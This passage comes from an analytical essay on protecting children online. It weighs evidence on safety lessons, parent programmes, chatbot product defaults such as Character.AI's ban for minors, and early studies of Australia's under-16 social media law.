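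Asking for help should stay useful longer than the other skills, but it is difficult to teach. Be Internet Awesome did not clearly make pupils more likely to ask their parents for help. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those users told a trusted adult.

Pupils can't check everything, so lessons might also teach them to choose what to check by how much harm a mistake could do. They would check a medicine dose against a second source, however reliable the chatbot seems, but not a film recommendation. This rule would still apply as models improve, but none of the trials described so far has tested it. Nor has any compared teaching clues with teaching habits a year later, after the technology has changed.

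### Teaching parents instead

Much of this happens at home, where a parent may be able to help. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

*Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of programmes that teach parents to manage their children's use of technology. In five randomised trials with 1,091 participants, the programmes reduced children's screen time by 0.47 standard deviations (95% range 0.08 to 0.85). Results varied from almost no reduction to a reduction of more than one standard deviation.

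The review's result from three quasi-experiments is unusable. The average effect is 1.90, in the direction of more screen time, with a range from −4.36 to 8.16. Zgambo and colleagues call this a large effect, but the range includes larger effects in both directions. They report in one place that the three studies hardly differed and in another that the studies differed enormously. A study of 12 people strongly influences the average.

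Even the randomised result is weak evidence about safety, because some of the children were toddlers and the outcome was screen time, which counts an hour less of football videos the same as an hour less with a manipulative companion. Only one study measured cyberbullying among the children, with 33 participants in the programme and 31 in the comparison group. It found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. None of the studies measured grooming. Parent programmes can probably reduce screen time for a few months, but whether they prevent abuse is unknown.

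### Changing the product

Safer defaults protect children even if they missed the lesson. A company can stop strangers from messaging children, or stop a chatbot from acting as a child's boyfriend. It can also decide how a chatbot responds to a child in distress. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental-health support, and companies could raise that figure without any lessons.

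Character.AI, a companion service whose users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities, took the strictest step so far in November 2025 by banning open-ended chat for minors. Robb, a co-author of Common Sense Media's research on companions, notes that the ban followed lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured whether the ban left young people less dependent or less distressed. They may have moved to general-purpose chatbots, lied about their age or gone back to their friends. Some may have felt the loss badly, especially those most attached to the chatbots. Counting the minors who no longer use Character.AI would not distinguish between these outcomes.

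Companies could find out more easily than schools can. The Japanese chat app tested its warnings on a random half of its users. A chatbot company could test a new default in the same way and survey both groups a few months later. But the company would hold the data and might not publish a bad result.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The law provides the best evidence so far on what happens when a government restricts young people's access to a popular technology, although it does not test limits on chatbots.

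eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online-safety regulator, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law and about three months after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used messaging services daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child said most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
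| Child said those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent did not know the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

*The last row covers only children who said they had used social media in the past four weeks.*

Fewer children had accounts, but they said they used social media about as often as before. Their sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress, wellbeing and use of AI chatbots did not clearly change. The study had no comparison group because the law applied to the whole country at once. Some of the changes could be seasonal, because the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time.

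For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents three months after the law began and compared those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be very similar except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. The researchers found no clear jump, and more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms.

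But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, which would be a very large effect for any law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A working law would produce that pattern, but with groups this small it may be chance.

A later survey is no more encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study published on 7 December. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had done both. The full sample's daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

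Weak enforcement explains much of this. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. eSafety enforces the law, so it has a reason to blame the platforms, but the children's answers support doing so. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by the evaluation's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, singles out the same figure. Nobody has yet tested a ban that platforms enforced, so the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward went too far when he concluded, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, that "a simple ban is ineffective".

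Better enforcement might still do little for adolescents' mental health, because reviews have found only small associations between it and social media use (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*).

The change in what children thought their friends were doing may prove more important than the lost accounts. A pupil who gives up an app alone loses touch with friends, whatever a lesson has taught. That loss is much smaller if everyone gives up the app together, and a law can coordinate that in a way a lesson for one class can't.

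A similar rule for chatbots could also reduce parents' awareness of their children's use. Under this law, some children may have hidden their use, or parents may have assumed that it had ended. Either way, a child who gets into trouble on a forbidden service has a new reason to keep quiet.

### Who should have to be careful?

Critics of online-safety education object that it asks children to cope with dangers that companies create. If a company designs a chatbot to keep people talking and a school teaches 13-year-olds to resist it, those who fail appear to be at fault. The company can also cite the lessons as proof that it takes safety seriously. The objection is stronger when the company pays for the lessons, as Google does. Even OpenAI has said that the responsibility should not fall mainly on families.

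Estellés and Doyle (2025), in *From safeguarding to critical digital citizenship?*, also found that most of 75 articles on online-safety education took a narrow view of digital citizenship and an uncritical view of technology. The goal was for pupils to behave responsibly online rather than to ask who built the system and who profits from it. Estellés and Doyle want lessons to cover risks such as discriminatory design, which pupils cannot remove by behaving well.

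They are also wary of "safeguarding", which protects children by limiting their access and treats them as passive victims, so their criticism doesn't lead straight to bans. They classified articles by the assumptions each one made and didn't compare results, so the review can't show that pupils who learn to criticise companies come to less harm.

Supporters of education can answer that product rules leave gaps. A company can't easily prevent a classmate from using another firm's image generator, or a fraudster from ringing a child's phone. Young people also grow out of age limits. When an Australian who has never had an account turns 16, they gain access to all the platforms at once and will need to know how to use them.

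Some supporters claim much more. *Digital literacy as a shield* (Sharifi, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that better digital literacy "consistently reduced" cyberbullying, privacy violations and exposure to harmful content. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, and "consistently" is hard to reconcile with the i-SAFE and Be Internet Awesome evaluations, in which behaviour did not clearly improve.

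A more modest defence of lessons is that the alternatives have even less evidence behind them. Researchers have run 44 randomised trials of school programmes on cyberbullying. There appear to be no outcome studies of limits on companion chatbots, and there are a few surveys from the first year of the Australian law. A government that replaced lessons with product rules would give up a small proven benefit, at least against bullying, for something that might work much better or not at all.

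That argument supports keeping the lessons that work, but it is a poor reason to delay product rules. Few companies test a rule until someone makes them adopt it, so demanding proof first would leave existing designs in place, and nobody has shown that those are safe either. Rules that take away something young people value do need more evidence, so the standard should be higher for cutting off a lonely teenager's main confidant than for switching off a "streak" counter.

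Lessons and product rules can also support each other. Pupils who think they will get into trouble for reporting a fake nude are unlikely to use a report button, and teaching them to report does little good if nobody answers the reports. Researchers could test the combination by randomly assigning schools to one of four groups: a lesson, a safer default on pupils' accounts, both, or neither. If the lesson helped only pupils without the safer default, schools could spend the time on something else where the default was in place. If the default worked better for pupils who had taken the lesson, companies and schools would both need to act.
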